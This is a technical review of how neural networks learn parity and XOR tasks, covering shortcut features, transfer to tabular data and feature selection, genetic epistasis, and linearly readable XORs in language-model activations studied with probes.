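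Learning x3 does not help the network find x1 and x2, unlike learning the first step of a staircase. Suppose a hidden unit responds only when x3 = +1. Among those examples, reversing the signs of both x1 and x2 leaves the label unchanged, so neither input alone correlates with the label, and the network still has to find the two together.

The network also learns the shortcut faster at first. A unit's weight on x3 grows from the first step even if it begins at zero. Its weights on x1 and x2 grow only in proportion to their size, as in plain XOR, and with n inputs each starts at about 1/√n of the norm of the unit's weight vector. With 10,000 inputs, the initial push towards the shortcut is therefore about a hundred times stronger than the push towards the interaction.

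The theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network whose layers train together on fresh batches, as in Glasgow's analysis. If λ shrinks faster than 1/log n, after about as many steps as plain XOR would take, the network has learned to copy x3, so its accuracy approaches 100 percent on examples where x3 matches the label and 0 percent where it does not.

Two effects then limit how much the network learns of the XOR feature. The network already classifies most examples confidently, so they contribute little to the gradient. The weights on x1 and x2 also receive a useful signal only from examples in which x1 and x2 determine whether a unit is on. Such examples become exponentially rare when the weight on x3 is large, because the irrelevant inputs must nearly cancel the contribution of x3. The XOR weights grow by no more than a power of log n, which is too little to overcome their small starting size.

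The theorem leaves open whether the network would eventually learn XOR, because it covers training only up to the time plain XOR would take and requires exceptions to the shortcut to become ever rarer as n increases. If λ stays fixed, the misclassified examples eventually stop the shortcut's growth. In simulations with 100 inputs and large enough λ, several units learned XOR later, around step 500. The network kept the shortcut and used separate groups of units for the two features.

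LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse this later stage in a simplified model of one unit. After the shortcut levels off, the XOR part grows exponentially at the rate

2λ(1 - λ)·ln((1 - λ)/λ).

The rate is 0.40 for λ = 0.1, 0.09 for λ = 0.01 and 0.014 for λ = 0.001. Learning therefore takes longer when exceptions are rarer, even if the data contain enough information to reject the shortcut. No one has yet proved this for a full network.

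*Complexity Matters* found similar behaviour in earlier experiments where both features were parities. The label was the parity of one set of inputs (the true feature), and the parity of a smaller, separate set (the shortcut) usually agreed with it. Simpler shortcuts and stronger agreement delayed learning of the true feature, and even a shortcut nearly as complex caused some delay. With fresh examples, a two-layer network of 100 units eventually learned the true feature perfectly, even at 99 percent agreement.

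The order of learning was less clear when both features were staircases. Each had easy and hard terms, so the network learned parts of both at the same time. This matters for methods that try to find exceptions to a shortcut by collecting a network's early mistakes, because they assume that the network learns the shortcut before the true feature. Tests with two pure parities of different sizes can make this assumption seem more reliable than it is.

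### Several noisy parities at once

In October 2026, Paren's *Sometimes less is more* trained fully connected networks and transformers on data containing several noisy parities, each computed on its own string of bits. The length of the string sets a feature's difficulty, and the share of examples in which the feature matches the label is its reliability. The two can vary independently. The fully connected networks had three layers, one more than the networks in most parity theory.

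The first experiment with many features used five weak ones and one strong one. Each weak feature had 2, 4 or 6 bits and matched the label 60 percent of the time. The strong feature had between 2 and 14 bits and always matched the label. A majority vote of the five weak features would be correct 68 percent of the time, so a network could reach moderate accuracy without using the strong one.

With 8,000 examples, both types of network fitted almost all of the training data but struggled to use strong features of 10 or more bits. When the weak features had only 2 bits, the networks struggled only with strong features of 14 bits. Training on fresh examples at every step improved the fully connected network throughout but often made the transformer worse, even with 100,000 steps.

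The transformer's problem was slow training. After 10,000 steps on a single noiseless 18-bit feature, its test accuracy was 76 percent with 8,000 different examples and 50 percent with 80,000. When Paren increased the steps in proportion to the data, test accuracy with 80,000 examples rose to 100 percent. More varied data can therefore make a transformer look unable to learn a feature that it would learn with more training.

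A second dataset contained five features arranged so that the most reliable was also the largest:

| Bits | Share of examples that match the label |
|---|---|
| 4 | 60% |
| 6 | 70% |
| 8 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 12 | 100% |

Whenever one feature was wrong, all the less reliable ones were wrong too, so combining them in a vote could not help. No network came close to 100 percent accuracy on new examples. With 8,000 training examples, a small transformer reached about 78 percent, well above the best fully connected network. With larger datasets, the fully connected networks did better, while the transformers never fully fit the training data.

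Across the experiments, transformers handled unreliable features better than fully connected networks did, but handled large features less well. The difference was slight when there were only two features, and with at least 80,000 examples both types of network used the better feature. The architecture may not be the only cause, because at the same width setting the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, and it also used a different learning rate and more regularisation.

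### Why parity can hide a preference for simple functions

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, flipped input bits at random in the training data, kept the original labels, and tested whether the model had learned the function that applies to clean inputs. Transformers often learned the parity of 4 out of 20 input bits, but typically failed on random functions of a few bits. They call parity performance "somewhat deceptive" as a test of whether a model can learn the clean function from noisy inputs.

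The Fourier expansion explains the difference. If each input flips with probability p, the best prediction from noisy inputs is the sign of the expansion after each term of order q is multiplied by (1 - 2p)^q. Parity has only one term, so its sign stays the same for any p below one half, and the best rule for noisy inputs is also the correct rule for clean ones.

When a label has terms of several orders, noise weakens the higher-order terms most, so the best prediction from noisy inputs can be simpler than the true rule. For the three-input staircase with values of +1 and -1, the best prediction is x1 alone once p exceeds 0.29. A model that learns this rule is optimal on noisy data but right on only 75 percent of clean inputs. Success on noisy parity therefore does not show that a model can recover a complex rule when a simpler one fits the noisy data at least as well.

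### Testing for a preference

Performance on pure parity is a poor predictor of performance on labels with a staircase. A network that fails on three-input parity for lack of data may have more than enough data to learn a staircase over the same inputs. Parity also can't be used to test which of two predictive features a network would use, because only one feature predicts the label.

To measure that preference, an experimenter must train the network on data that contains both features and test it on examples where they disagree. Overall accuracy can hide a preference for the simpler feature. If x3 matches an XOR label in 95 percent of examples, a network that copies x3 scores 95 percent overall but 0 percent on the remaining examples.

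## Do lessons from parity carry over to real datasets?

Some training techniques that help networks learn parity also help on real tabular data. The number of examples that parity requires is a much poorer guide to how many a real dataset requires, because individual features in real data usually carry some information about the label.

### Wide networks with sparse starting weights

Edelman and colleagues had found that wide hidden layers and sparse starting weights reduce the number of examples needed for parity. They then tried both on tabular data, in which each column is a different measurement. They list three properties that make such data difficult for ordinary networks, all of which parity shares:

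- Each column has its own meaning, so mixing the columns together loses useful structure.
- Many columns are uninformative.
- The label can change abruptly when an input changes slightly.

The test used 16 classification tasks from fields such as health care, finance and physics, which Grinsztajn and colleagues assembled in 2022 to compare networks with tree-based methods. The tasks have between 8 and 420 inputs and between 3,434 and 940,160 examples. Edelman and colleagues trained networks with one to three hidden layers of 100 to 30,000 units, and some wider ones, on the full training data and on random subsets as small as a thousandth of it. They repeated each setting 100 times and compared the median error of the best network with that of the best random forest.

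Wider networks nearly always had lower errors. Sparse starting weights helped on some tasks, mostly when the training set was very small, and two nonzero weights per unit worked better than four, as on parity. The number of tasks on which each method had the lower error was:

| Share of training data | Network | Equal | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 1% | 2 | 0 | 14 |

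With all the data, the network and the random forest differed by less than one percentage point on half of the tasks. The network's largest win was on a dataset of forest cover types, where its error was 6.3 percent and the random forest's was 19.1 percent. The random forest did no better there with all the data than with a tenth of it, so its settings may have limited its accuracy. With 1 percent of the data, the network won on two tasks, and on one of them both methods had errors above 46 percent. Wide, sparse networks therefore compete with random forests when data are plentiful, but they usually lose on small samples, where the parity results would suggest the greatest benefit.

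A fairer measure of the techniques is how much they improve on ordinary networks. The ordinary networks tuned by Grinsztajn and colleagues had higher errors than the networks using these techniques on 12 of the 16 tasks, although the two groups evaluated their models differently.

Two details of the parity experiments did not carry over to real datasets. Networks with one hidden layer, the kind that most parity theory describes, did worse than deeper ones in almost every case. Weight decay strongly affects whether a network learns parity from a fixed dataset, but it made little difference on the real datasets.

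Edelman and colleagues suggest that width helps in both settings because a wide network contains more units that happen to start on useful inputs. They tested this only on parity, by resetting and retraining selected units. Sparse starting weights could also help because a unit that begins with two inputs picks up less noise from uninformative columns. This is useful even if every relevant column affects the label separately, so lower error on tabular data is not evidence that the data contain parity-like interactions.

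### Pruning on five small datasets

Guo and Barbu developed their pruning method on continuous parity and then applied it to real data. The method removes hidden units and then inputs during training. In their parity runs, it removed about two thirds of the network's 1,024 units in the first ten passes of pruning and the rest of the surplus units over roughly the next hundred.

Pruning made a large difference on parity. With k = 4, n = 40 and 3,000 examples, Guo reports a test AUC of 0.72 for the best ordinary network, 0.95 after pruning units and 0.98 after also removing inputs. Retraining the pruned network from new random weights gave only 0.53. The pruned network's advantage therefore came from the weights it learned before pruning, not from its small size.

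The gains on five datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection, were much smaller. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the best ordinary network, an ordinary network about as small as the pruned one, and the pruned network:

| Dataset | Best ordinary | Small ordinary | Pruned | Weights, best ordinary | Weights, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Evaluation | 100.00 | 98.23 | 100.00 | 1,600 | 152 |
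| Image Segmentation | 96.87 | 96.27 | 98.40 | 6,656 | 364 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.80 | 98.25 | 99.01 | 37,888 | 1,952 |
| Multiple Features | 97.85 | 95.45 | 98.15 | 14,464 | 903 |
| ISOLET (spoken letters) | 96.73 | 94.31 | 96.91 | 41,152 | 5,801 |

Pruning clearly produces better small networks than training small networks directly. Its advantage over the best ordinary network is harder to establish. On Image Segmentation, the difference is about seven of 462 test images. On the last three datasets, it is one to three test examples, which is less than or about equal to the variation between runs. Guo and Barbu also recorded the best test accuracy from each run, and they appear to have used test accuracy to choose how far to prune, which would favour the pruned networks.

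The choice of datasets further limits the comparison with parity. Guo and Barbu kept only datasets with fewer than 10,000 examples on which an ordinary network with one hidden layer already generalised reasonably well. They reasoned that large datasets are easy to train on without pruning, and that a dataset on which networks rarely succeed may have no good solution. But networks also fail on parity when many inputs are irrelevant, so requiring reasonable generalisation excludes the real datasets most likely to resemble it. The Car Evaluation dataset contains all 1,728 combinations of six attributes, labelled by a hand-built decision model, rather than a sample of real cars.

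The results support pruning as a way to get compact, accurate networks. They do not show that the five datasets contain high-order interactions, because Guo and Barbu did not measure these.

### Finding XOR inputs among decoys

Several groups use XOR to test feature selection, the task of finding which inputs matter. In *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 examples with two relevant inputs, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The label depends on whether the two fall on the same side of 0.5. They then added irrelevant inputs, or decoys, until each example had 2,048 inputs.

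Each method ranked the inputs, and its score was the percentage of relevant inputs among its top two, averaged over 11 dataset sizes. A random ranking would score 18 percent on average, mostly because the smallest dataset has no decoys. For comparison, Passemiers and colleagues included a second task in which positive examples form a ring in the plane of two inputs. In that task each relevant input carries some information by itself. They also ranked the methods on 11 datasets from earlier benchmarks by training a random forest on the inputs that each method selected. Some of the results were:

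| Method | How it scores inputs | XOR | Ring | Average rank on 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LassoNet | Network trained with a penalty that removes inputs | 81.8 | 34.8 | 7.2 |
| Relief | Comparison of each example with its nearest neighbours | 72.7 | 40.2 | 9.5 |
| CancelOut (sigmoid) | Network with a trainable weight for each input | 60.6 | 34.1 | 7.8 |
| Input × Gradient | Sensitivity of a trained network's output | 57.6 | 34.1 | 7.5 |
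| Random forest | Usefulness of each input for splitting the data | 54.5 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| Mutual information | Dependence of the label on each input alone | 18.2 | 92.6 | 9.8 |
| mRMR | Individually informative inputs that do not overlap | 11.4 | 100.0 | 14.4 |

Methods that examine inputs one at a time do no better than chance on XOR but do very well on the ring. Random forests have a related weakness, because a tree chooses each split by how well it separates the labels, and on XOR no first split on a relevant input separates them at all. The tree can start to separate the labels only after it has split on one relevant input by luck.

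XOR was also hard for most of the networks, whose performance dropped sharply with 128 or more inputs, but LassoNet kept its AUC above 0.9 with up to 512. Even a twelve-hour search over network settings did not solve the problem when there were many decoys. Yet 1,000 examples were enough to identify the right pair of inputs. With 2,048 inputs there are about 2.1 million pairs, and only the right pair's XOR would match the label on every example. An exhaustive search would find that pair every time, provided that the user knew the label was an XOR with thresholds at 0.5.

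Across all 21 methods in the benchmark, XOR scores are somewhat related to rankings on the 11 real datasets, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, where 1 would mean the same order. For the ring, the correlation is about 0.4. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because ten of the methods interpret the same kind of network and so aren't independent comparisons. Many of the differences on real data were also in the third decimal place, and methods that ran for more than three days automatically received the lowest rank. Some methods ranked very differently on XOR and real data, which matters for anyone choosing a method. Random forests came fourteenth on XOR but first on the datasets, and mutual information was at chance on XOR but came eighth on the datasets.

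One of the 11 datasets, Madelon, is artificial and resembles XOR. Its points cluster at the 32 corners of a five-dimensional cube, and each cluster has a random label. The dataset contains the five coordinates, 15 linear combinations of them and 480 irrelevant features. On Madelon, Guo reports test errors of 40.1 percent for an ordinary network, 15.5 percent for XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees), 12.2 percent for a random forest and 7.8 percent for a pruned network.

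The pruned network needed help from boosted trees to find the relevant inputs. Guo first trained boosted trees on random subsets of the data and used the inputs in each tree as a candidate set, then trained and pruned networks on about 400 of these sets. On continuous parity with 100 inputs, the boosted trees predicted new examples badly, but some of them contained all the relevant inputs. Trees and networks can therefore be useful together even when each fails alone.

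Random labels on a five-dimensional cube are much easier to learn than parity. On average, a random assignment spreads the label's variation evenly over the 31 nonconstant terms of the Fourier expansion, so about 16 percent comes from single coordinates, 32 percent from pairs, 32 percent from triples, and only 3 percent from the five-way parity. Relevant inputs can therefore be detected one at a time even in Madelon, which researchers describe as a generalisation of XOR. This is consistent with mutual information's score of 0.83 on Madelon, compared with 0.61 to 0.65 for most methods based on interpreting a network.

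Results for trees also vary between XOR benchmarks. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) used binary inputs and compared a network that learns a gate for each input with about eight other methods. Only the tree-based methods and the gated network reliably ranked the two relevant inputs first. There is therefore no single standard "XOR with decoys" test, and scores depend on the type of input and the numbers of decoys and examples.

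*A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* objects to toy synthetic data in general, and to benchmarks that do not check how well a model predicts from the inputs it selects. The second objection applies to the XOR score of Passemiers and colleagues, which measures only the ranking of inputs, but not to their tests on real data.

### How much do single inputs reveal?

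Passemiers and colleagues state that most real inputs have different distributions in different classes, and so carry some signal individually. They do not measure this directly, but their results roughly support it. On the ten datasets other than Madelon, selecting inputs by mutual information, which cannot detect a pure interaction, scored within 0.01 of the best method on nine and within 0.023 on the tenth.

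This result suggests only that good predictions rarely depended on inputs with no individual signal. Those datasets may still contain interactions, since the random forest that made the predictions could combine the selected inputs in any way. The selection was also lenient, keeping half of all inputs on six of the datasets.

*What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (McCarter, 2025) reports that a linear model did best at classifying 57 tissue samples as normal, biopsy or cancer from the expression levels of 22,283 genes. The model was logistic regression, which uses only a weighted sum of the inputs and cannot represent XOR, and it beat XGBoost and a nonlinear support vector machine. However, 22,283 genes form 248 million pairs, too many to search reliably with 57 samples. An interaction could exist and still be impossible to find, so the best available model would be linear whether or not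 the data contained interactions.

An input can also be useful without being correlated with the target on its own or interacting with another input. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise and a second sensor records only the noise. The second reading alone carries no information about the signal, but subtracting it from the first recovers the signal exactly. Statisticians call the second input a suppressor variable. A linear model can use it, so a useful input with no individual correlation does not prove an XOR-like interaction.

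None of these comparisons measures how much of the predictable variation is due to single inputs, how much to pairs and how much to larger groups. That breakdown would be the most direct measure of how closely a dataset resembles parity, but it would need careful interpretation, as genetics illustrates.

### Interactions between genes

Geneticists call interactions between genetic variants epistasis, and often simulate it with XOR. Whether such an interaction leaves any signal in single variants depends on how common the variants are. Suppose that a trait y is the product of k variants, each coded as -1 for carriers and +1 for everyone else, and that the variants are independent. If each has mean μ, the part of the variance due to groups of j variants is

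C(k,j)·μ^(2(k-j))·(1 - μ²)^j.

The table gives the resulting percentages of the trait's variance:

| Carriers of each variant | k | Single variants | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 25% | 2 | 40 | 60 | – |
| 10% | 2 | 78 | 22 | – |
| 50% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 3 | 14 | 43 | 43 |
| 10% | 3 | 60 | 34 | 6 |

If a trait is exactly the XOR of two variants, each carried by a tenth of the population, single-variant effects account for 78 percent of its variance. A study that finds mostly single-variant effects therefore cannot rule out an XOR mechanism. Such a mechanism would seldom be as hard to detect as XOR on uniform inputs, because few variants are carried by exactly half the population.

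Simulation designers can hide the single-variant signal at other frequencies by adjusting the risk for each combination of variants. In a population with frequencies the adjustment wasn't designed for, the same risks would produce visible single-variant effects. Success on simulated pure epistasis is therefore evidence that a method can find such interactions, but not that they are common in nature.

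The simulations are still useful for finding faults in software. *Benchmarking Relief-Based Feature Selection Methods for Bioinformatics Data Mining* (2017) used noiseless XOR labels with two to five relevant inputs. Every method that goes beyond single inputs easily solved the two-input case. Only one method solved all four cases. It repeatedly fits randomised trees and discards the lowest-ranked inputs, and the paper predicts that it would soon fail with more than 20 inputs.

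When three inputs were relevant, some versions of Relief consistently ranked them last. These versions compare each example with a large share of the others instead of only its closest neighbours. Users usually discard the lowest-ranked inputs, which in this case would remove the ones that determine the label.

*STREAMLINE* (2023) describes a similar problem in an automated pipeline for biomedical data. A failure on simulated XOR data came from the default step that removes inputs before training. With that step switched off, the best models for four-input XOR relied on the correct inputs. This lesson applies to real data, because no later model can recover an interaction among inputs that a pipeline has removed by screening them individually.

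### Parity and tabular foundation models

Since these comparisons, tabular foundation models have become the main competitors to tree-based methods. These models are transformers pretrained on a very large number of synthetic tables. For a new task, they take the labelled rows as input and predict the remaining labels without changing their weights. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) reports that they now frequently match or beat tree-based methods, though their accuracy depends heavily on how many labelled rows they receive.

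McCarter tested one of them, TabPFN-v2, on parity with 3 to 10 inputs, all relevant. Its accuracy was above 99 percent with ten inputs and 127 labelled examples. Methods that assume similar inputs have similar labels do badly on this task, so the model must have used some other regularity.

The test is quite different from (n,k)-parity with many irrelevant inputs. With ten inputs there are only 1,024 possible parities, and 127 examples are far more than enough to tell them apart. When every input is relevant, the label also depends only on the number of ones, so the model does not have to search for a small relevant set. Its training on synthetic tables may have included similar rules, in which case it needed the 127 examples only to identify which rule applied. Adding irrelevant inputs while keeping the number of relevant ones fixed would distinguish between these explanations.

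McCarter's other tests show that a model's performance on one synthetic task is a poor guide to how it behaves in general. The original TabPFN failed to continue a simple alternating pattern along a single input, and its predictions moved closer to 50 percent as the pattern repeated more often. TabPFN-v2 did well on parity but behaved worse than the original on simple one- and two-dimensional problems. McCarter did not compare parity scores with accuracy on real data across a range of tabular models, so the experiment cannot establish whether parity scores would help a practitioner choose a model.

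### Techniques and sample counts

A training technique can carry over from parity to real data even if it works for partly different reasons. For example, sparse starting weights help with irrelevant columns whether or not the relevant ones interact. Researchers can test such a technique on the new dataset. Predictions of how much data a task requires carry over less readily, because they depend on which features or interactions contain the signal.

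The learning curves that Edelman and colleagues report for real datasets look very different from those for parity. On a task called "pol", which has 27 inputs, the random forest reached 10 percent error with about 90 examples and 2.1 percent with all of the roughly 9,000 training examples. On a credit dataset, the forest's error was 24.8 percent with about 150 examples and 22.0 percent with 15,000. A network learning parity typically stays at chance until it has enough data and then becomes almost perfect. A gradual curve that starts well below 50 percent error suggests that simple patterns provide much of the accuracy.

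For three-input parity with n = 27, the usual estimate of n² gives 729 examples, ignoring constants. Despite this estimate, 90 examples may still be useful on "pol". The estimate can also be far too low. If the correlation between a real label and an interaction is 0.1 instead of 1, the signal in the gradient is ten times weaker, and detecting it takes about 100 times as many examples.

A researcher can find out how much data is needed to learn an interaction in a real dataset by training two models on increasingly large samples. One model only adds up the effects of single inputs, and the other can also combine inputs. The sample size at which the second model starts to predict new examples better than the first is a direct estimate of the data needed for that dataset and learning method.

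## What does it show when the XOR of two features can be read from a language model?

In most parity experiments, the experimenter chooses the inputs. To study a language model, researchers must first find the features inside it, usually with linear probes. In 2024, researchers found that they could use linear probes to read both simple features of a sentence and XORs of unrelated features, for which the model had no obvious use.

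### What a linear probe can read

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict some property of the text from these activations while the model stays fixed. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a probe succeeds if a flat boundary separates the activations for text that has the property from those for text that doesn't.

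Suppose a model stores two features a and b, each 0 or 1, along separate directions. A linear probe can then compute "a and b" by testing whether a + b > 1.5, and "a or b" by testing whether a + b > 0.5. It can't compute a XOR b from these two directions alone, because XOR is true only when a + b is between 0.5 and 1.5, and a linear probe has only one threshold.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, placed two such features in a 64-dimensional space using a random linear map and a shift. A linear probe trained to detect whether the features were equal scored 0.501, which is chance, while a quadratic probe, which can also multiply activations together, scored 1.000. More data would not have helped the linear probe. A linear threshold that computes "or" would be right 75 percent of the time, but logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, gives weights near zero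 when the four combinations of feature values are equally common.

If a linear probe reads an XOR almost perfectly, the activations must therefore contain something that depends on both features jointly.

### Marks's experiments

The question came up in a discussion of contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a "truth" direction without labels. The method runs the model on each statement twice, once followed by "true" and once by "false", and subtracts each group's average activation from the activations in that group, so that a probe can no longer detect which word came last. It then searches for a probe that gives the two versions opposite answers. Researchers at Google DeepMind added a random word, "banana" or "shed", to the prompts, and the method found a probe for that word instead of truth. To give the two versions opposite answers, the probe had to read the XOR of the random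 word and the final "true" or "false".

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, doubted that a linear probe could read the XOR of two features from a language model. Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that a model that linearly represents two features may also represent their XOR, even when it has no obvious reason to use it. Shah guessed that this was common but did not claim that it holds for all features. Marks ran experiments to refute the idea, but the results confirmed it.

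Marks used 1,500 statements about which country a city is in, and their 1,500 negations, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela". Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and the other half with "Bob:", and each negation began with the same name as its original. Each text therefore had three features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true.

Marks took LLaMA-2-13B's 5,120 layer-14 activations at the final full stop of each statement, trained probes on 2,400 statements and tested them on the other 600. With more activations than training statements, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, so only accuracy on the test statements is informative. Marks found perfect or nearly perfect probes for every XOR tested, including "Alice" XOR "not", which has no natural meaning.

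Several further tests narrowed down the explanation:

- Marks subtracted the average activations of negated and unnegated statements separately. A probe could then no longer read "not", but it could still read the XORs that involve "not".
- The result held when the name came at the end, and for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".
- Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the weights' overall statistics. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", but their XOR no better than the 75 percent that "or" achieves.

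Some probes on the shuffled model scored below 50 percent. Marks attributed this to the small, paired dataset. If a country's name happened to appear in more true statements than false ones in the training set, it had to appear in more false statements than true ones in the test set.

Other attempts produced weaker results. One researcher used a different model, with "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews as the features. Probes read each feature with over 90 percent accuracy but the XOR with at most 75 percent. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, a probe exceeded 75 percent only in the last layer.

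An older experiment also suggests that some XORs are not linearly readable. Li and colleagues trained nonlinear probes on a model of the board game Othello to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Later work, described in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, found a simpler, linear representation of whether a piece belongs to the player about to move. For an occupied square, "black" is the XOR of "belongs to the player about to move" and "white is about to move". If the model made every XOR linearly readable, a linear probe for colour would also have worked.

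Lee and Kondor tested two larger Pythia models on texts that stated whether each of three propositions, A, B and C, was true. They trained a linear probe for each proposition, then tried to predict XORs from the three probe scores alone. At all six layers tested in each model, predicting A XOR B required products of two scores, and predicting three-way parity required products of three. For parity, a linear rule did no better than chance and a quadratic rule scored at most 0.68. These results do not contradict Marks, because keeping only the three scores discarded any other direction in which the model might have stored an XOR.

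### XOR as a by-product

A model does not need to compute XOR for a probe to read it. For features that are 0 or 1,

a XOR b = a + b - 2·(a and b).

The two-unit ReLU network for XOR computes a + b - 2(a and b), where "a and b" is the output of its second unit. If a language model stores "a and b" as a number along a third direction, a probe with weights 1, 1 and -2 on a, b and "a and b" reads the XOR exactly. Almost any other function f(a, b) would work equally well in place of "a and b", because the only requirement is that f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) is not zero, meaning that the effect of a on f depends on b.

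Even slight interference between two features is enough to make their XOR linearly readable. Suppose that a unit's output f is 0 when a is off, 1 when only a is on, and 0.9 when both a and b are on. Then f = a - 0.1·(a and b), and the XOR equals 20f - 19a + b. The large weights amplify noise, so an error of 0.02 in f becomes an error of 0.4 in the XOR. A probe that relied on a single unit like this would be poor, but averaging over many such units could make it good.

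One reader of Marks's results suggested that when some of the same attention heads in a transformer (the parts that move information between tokens) carry both features, each feature arrives slightly weaker if the other is present. A probe can use this difference to read the XOR, even though the difference doesn't help the model.

### Many pairs in one layer

With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so a model could not give each pair its own unit. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model does not need a separate unit for each pair if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are on at once. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, along nearly perpendicular directions.

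In their construction, each ReLU unit has weight 1 on a random subset of the features, weight 0 on the others, and a constant of -1. It therefore outputs zero unless at least two features in its subset are on. To read "a and b", a probe averages all the units whose subsets contain both. When a and b are on, all of these units are active. When only one is on, a unit is active only if its subset contains another feature that is on. This is rare, and averaging makes the resulting error small.

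For a fixed error and a fixed number of active features, the required number of units grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. If the inputs are in superposition, it grows roughly as the square root of the number of features. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs readable, and they suggest this may explain the XORs Marks reported.

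These results are about very large networks. In *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025), a small network with 1,000 ReLU units learned to output all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 features, with three features on at a time. Unlike in the sparse construction, every unit responded to every feature, with one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or -0.25.

For any pair of features, the units fall into four groups, according to which weight each feature has. Group A has the positive weight on both, B1 only on a, B2 only on b, and C on neither. With a constant of 0.05 and no other features on, their outputs are:

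| a | b | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A weighted sum of these four columns can give any function of a and b. For example, 4·(A - B1 - B2 + C) is "a and b", and (20/3)·(B1 + B2 - 2C) is a XOR b. The network was trained only on AND, but XOR could be read from it too. Other active features add noise, but averaging over many units reduces it. Training began to produce worse solutions when ten or more features were active at once.

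This saving requires sparse features. If the features were independent fair coin flips, their pairwise XORs would be uncorrelated, and the counting argument for fixed features would apply. A linear readout of 1,000 units could then account for only about 20 percent of the variance of the 4,950 XORs, on average. An experiment by another reader, in response to Marks, fits this limit. The reader passed random +1/-1 inputs through ten random ReLU layers and found that a probe could read XORs only when the input contained many copies of each feature. The theorem on random weights is therefore compatible with the failure of Marks's shuffled model, because that model's layers may not have received clean, sparse features.

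A trained network may also compute only the combinations it needs. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small ReLU networks on particular logical formulas. After training, the inputs that a formula combines shared a set of units, and the sets for different combinations overlapped. As the formulas grew, the network could no longer fit all these sets, and its accuracy fell sharply. Newgas's network, by contrast, made every pair readable because its training objective required it to.

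### Useful or accidental?

Shah suggested that storing XORs could be useful. If a, b and a XOR b have separate directions, later layers can read any Boolean function of the two features linearly. Early layers might compute many such combinations, and later layers might then select those that matter for the text. When a statement is followed by "true" or "false", the XOR is clearly useful, because combining the statement's truth with the answer given determines whether that answer is correct.

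This explanation is less convincing for "banana" XOR "true". The model would have to compute XORs indiscriminately, and 20 features have about a million possible XORs if groups larger than pairs are included. Interference is a more natural explanation for useless pairs. If it is the cause, XORs of three or more features should be harder to read, because the joint effect of several features is usually weaker.

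The shuffled model rules out the simplest accidental explanation, that any large network makes XORs readable whatever its weights. The trained model may still have learned to compute XORs because it uses them, or they may be a side effect of other computation it learned. A side effect seems more likely for arbitrary pairs of features, because the small networks show that it can happen and it does not require the model to have any use for the XOR. Marks also leaned towards this explanation, but was surprised that a side effect could support nearly perfect probes.

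Probe accuracy alone cannot show whether a model uses the XOR of two features. Hänni and colleagues warn that a model can leave a concept unused even when the concept is readable and explains much of the variation in the activations. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) adds that the scores of two probes do not show how much each feature contributes to a representation. A better test would be to remove the XOR direction from the activations and measure whether the model's output changes.

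### Probes trained while one feature stays constant

Readable XORs create a problem for probes, whatever makes the XORs readable. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a on texts in which b is always 0. On these texts a XOR b equals a, so the probe could learn either one. A probe that learned a XOR b would be wrong about a when b is 1.

The probe normally learns a mixture of the two directions. Let A be the size of the variation along the a direction and X its size along the XOR direction. If the two are perpendicular and noise is equal in all directions, the best probe weights them in proportion to A and X. When b changes, its margin (how far its score lies from the boundary) becomes the original margin times

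(A² - X²)/(A² + X²).

If A equals X, the margin is zero and the probe performs at chance, as Marks originally argued. If A is twice X, 60 percent of the margin remains and the probe still works. If X is twice A, the probe gives confident wrong answers.

Shah replied that basic features are more salient, meaning that activations vary more along their directions. Marks's data support this. "Not" appeared in the direction of greatest variation and "Alice" in the third-greatest, while their XOR was visible only from about the seventh onward. A truth probe that Marks trained on "Alice" statements also worked on "Bob" statements.

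Newgas gives a further reason, which concerns the size of the weights a probe needs. In the small network, one readout for the basic feature a is 4A + (8/3)·B1 - 4·B2 - (8/3)·C, where the letters stand for the average outputs of the four groups. When three quarters of the network's weights are positive, as was typical, the norm of the corresponding readout for XOR is about 3.5 times as large. Most probe training penalises large weights, so it favours a. Newgas notes that this preference can reverse with some penalties and proportions of positive weights.

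### When the XOR is the more salient feature

The more salient feature is not always the one the researcher wants, as negation shows. Marks's truth probe transferred from "Alice" to "Bob", but much less well from unnegated to negated statements. A statement that places a city in a country is true if the two match and it has no "not", or if they don't match and it has one. Truth is therefore the XOR of "match" and "not", and a model may represent the match before it computes the truth.

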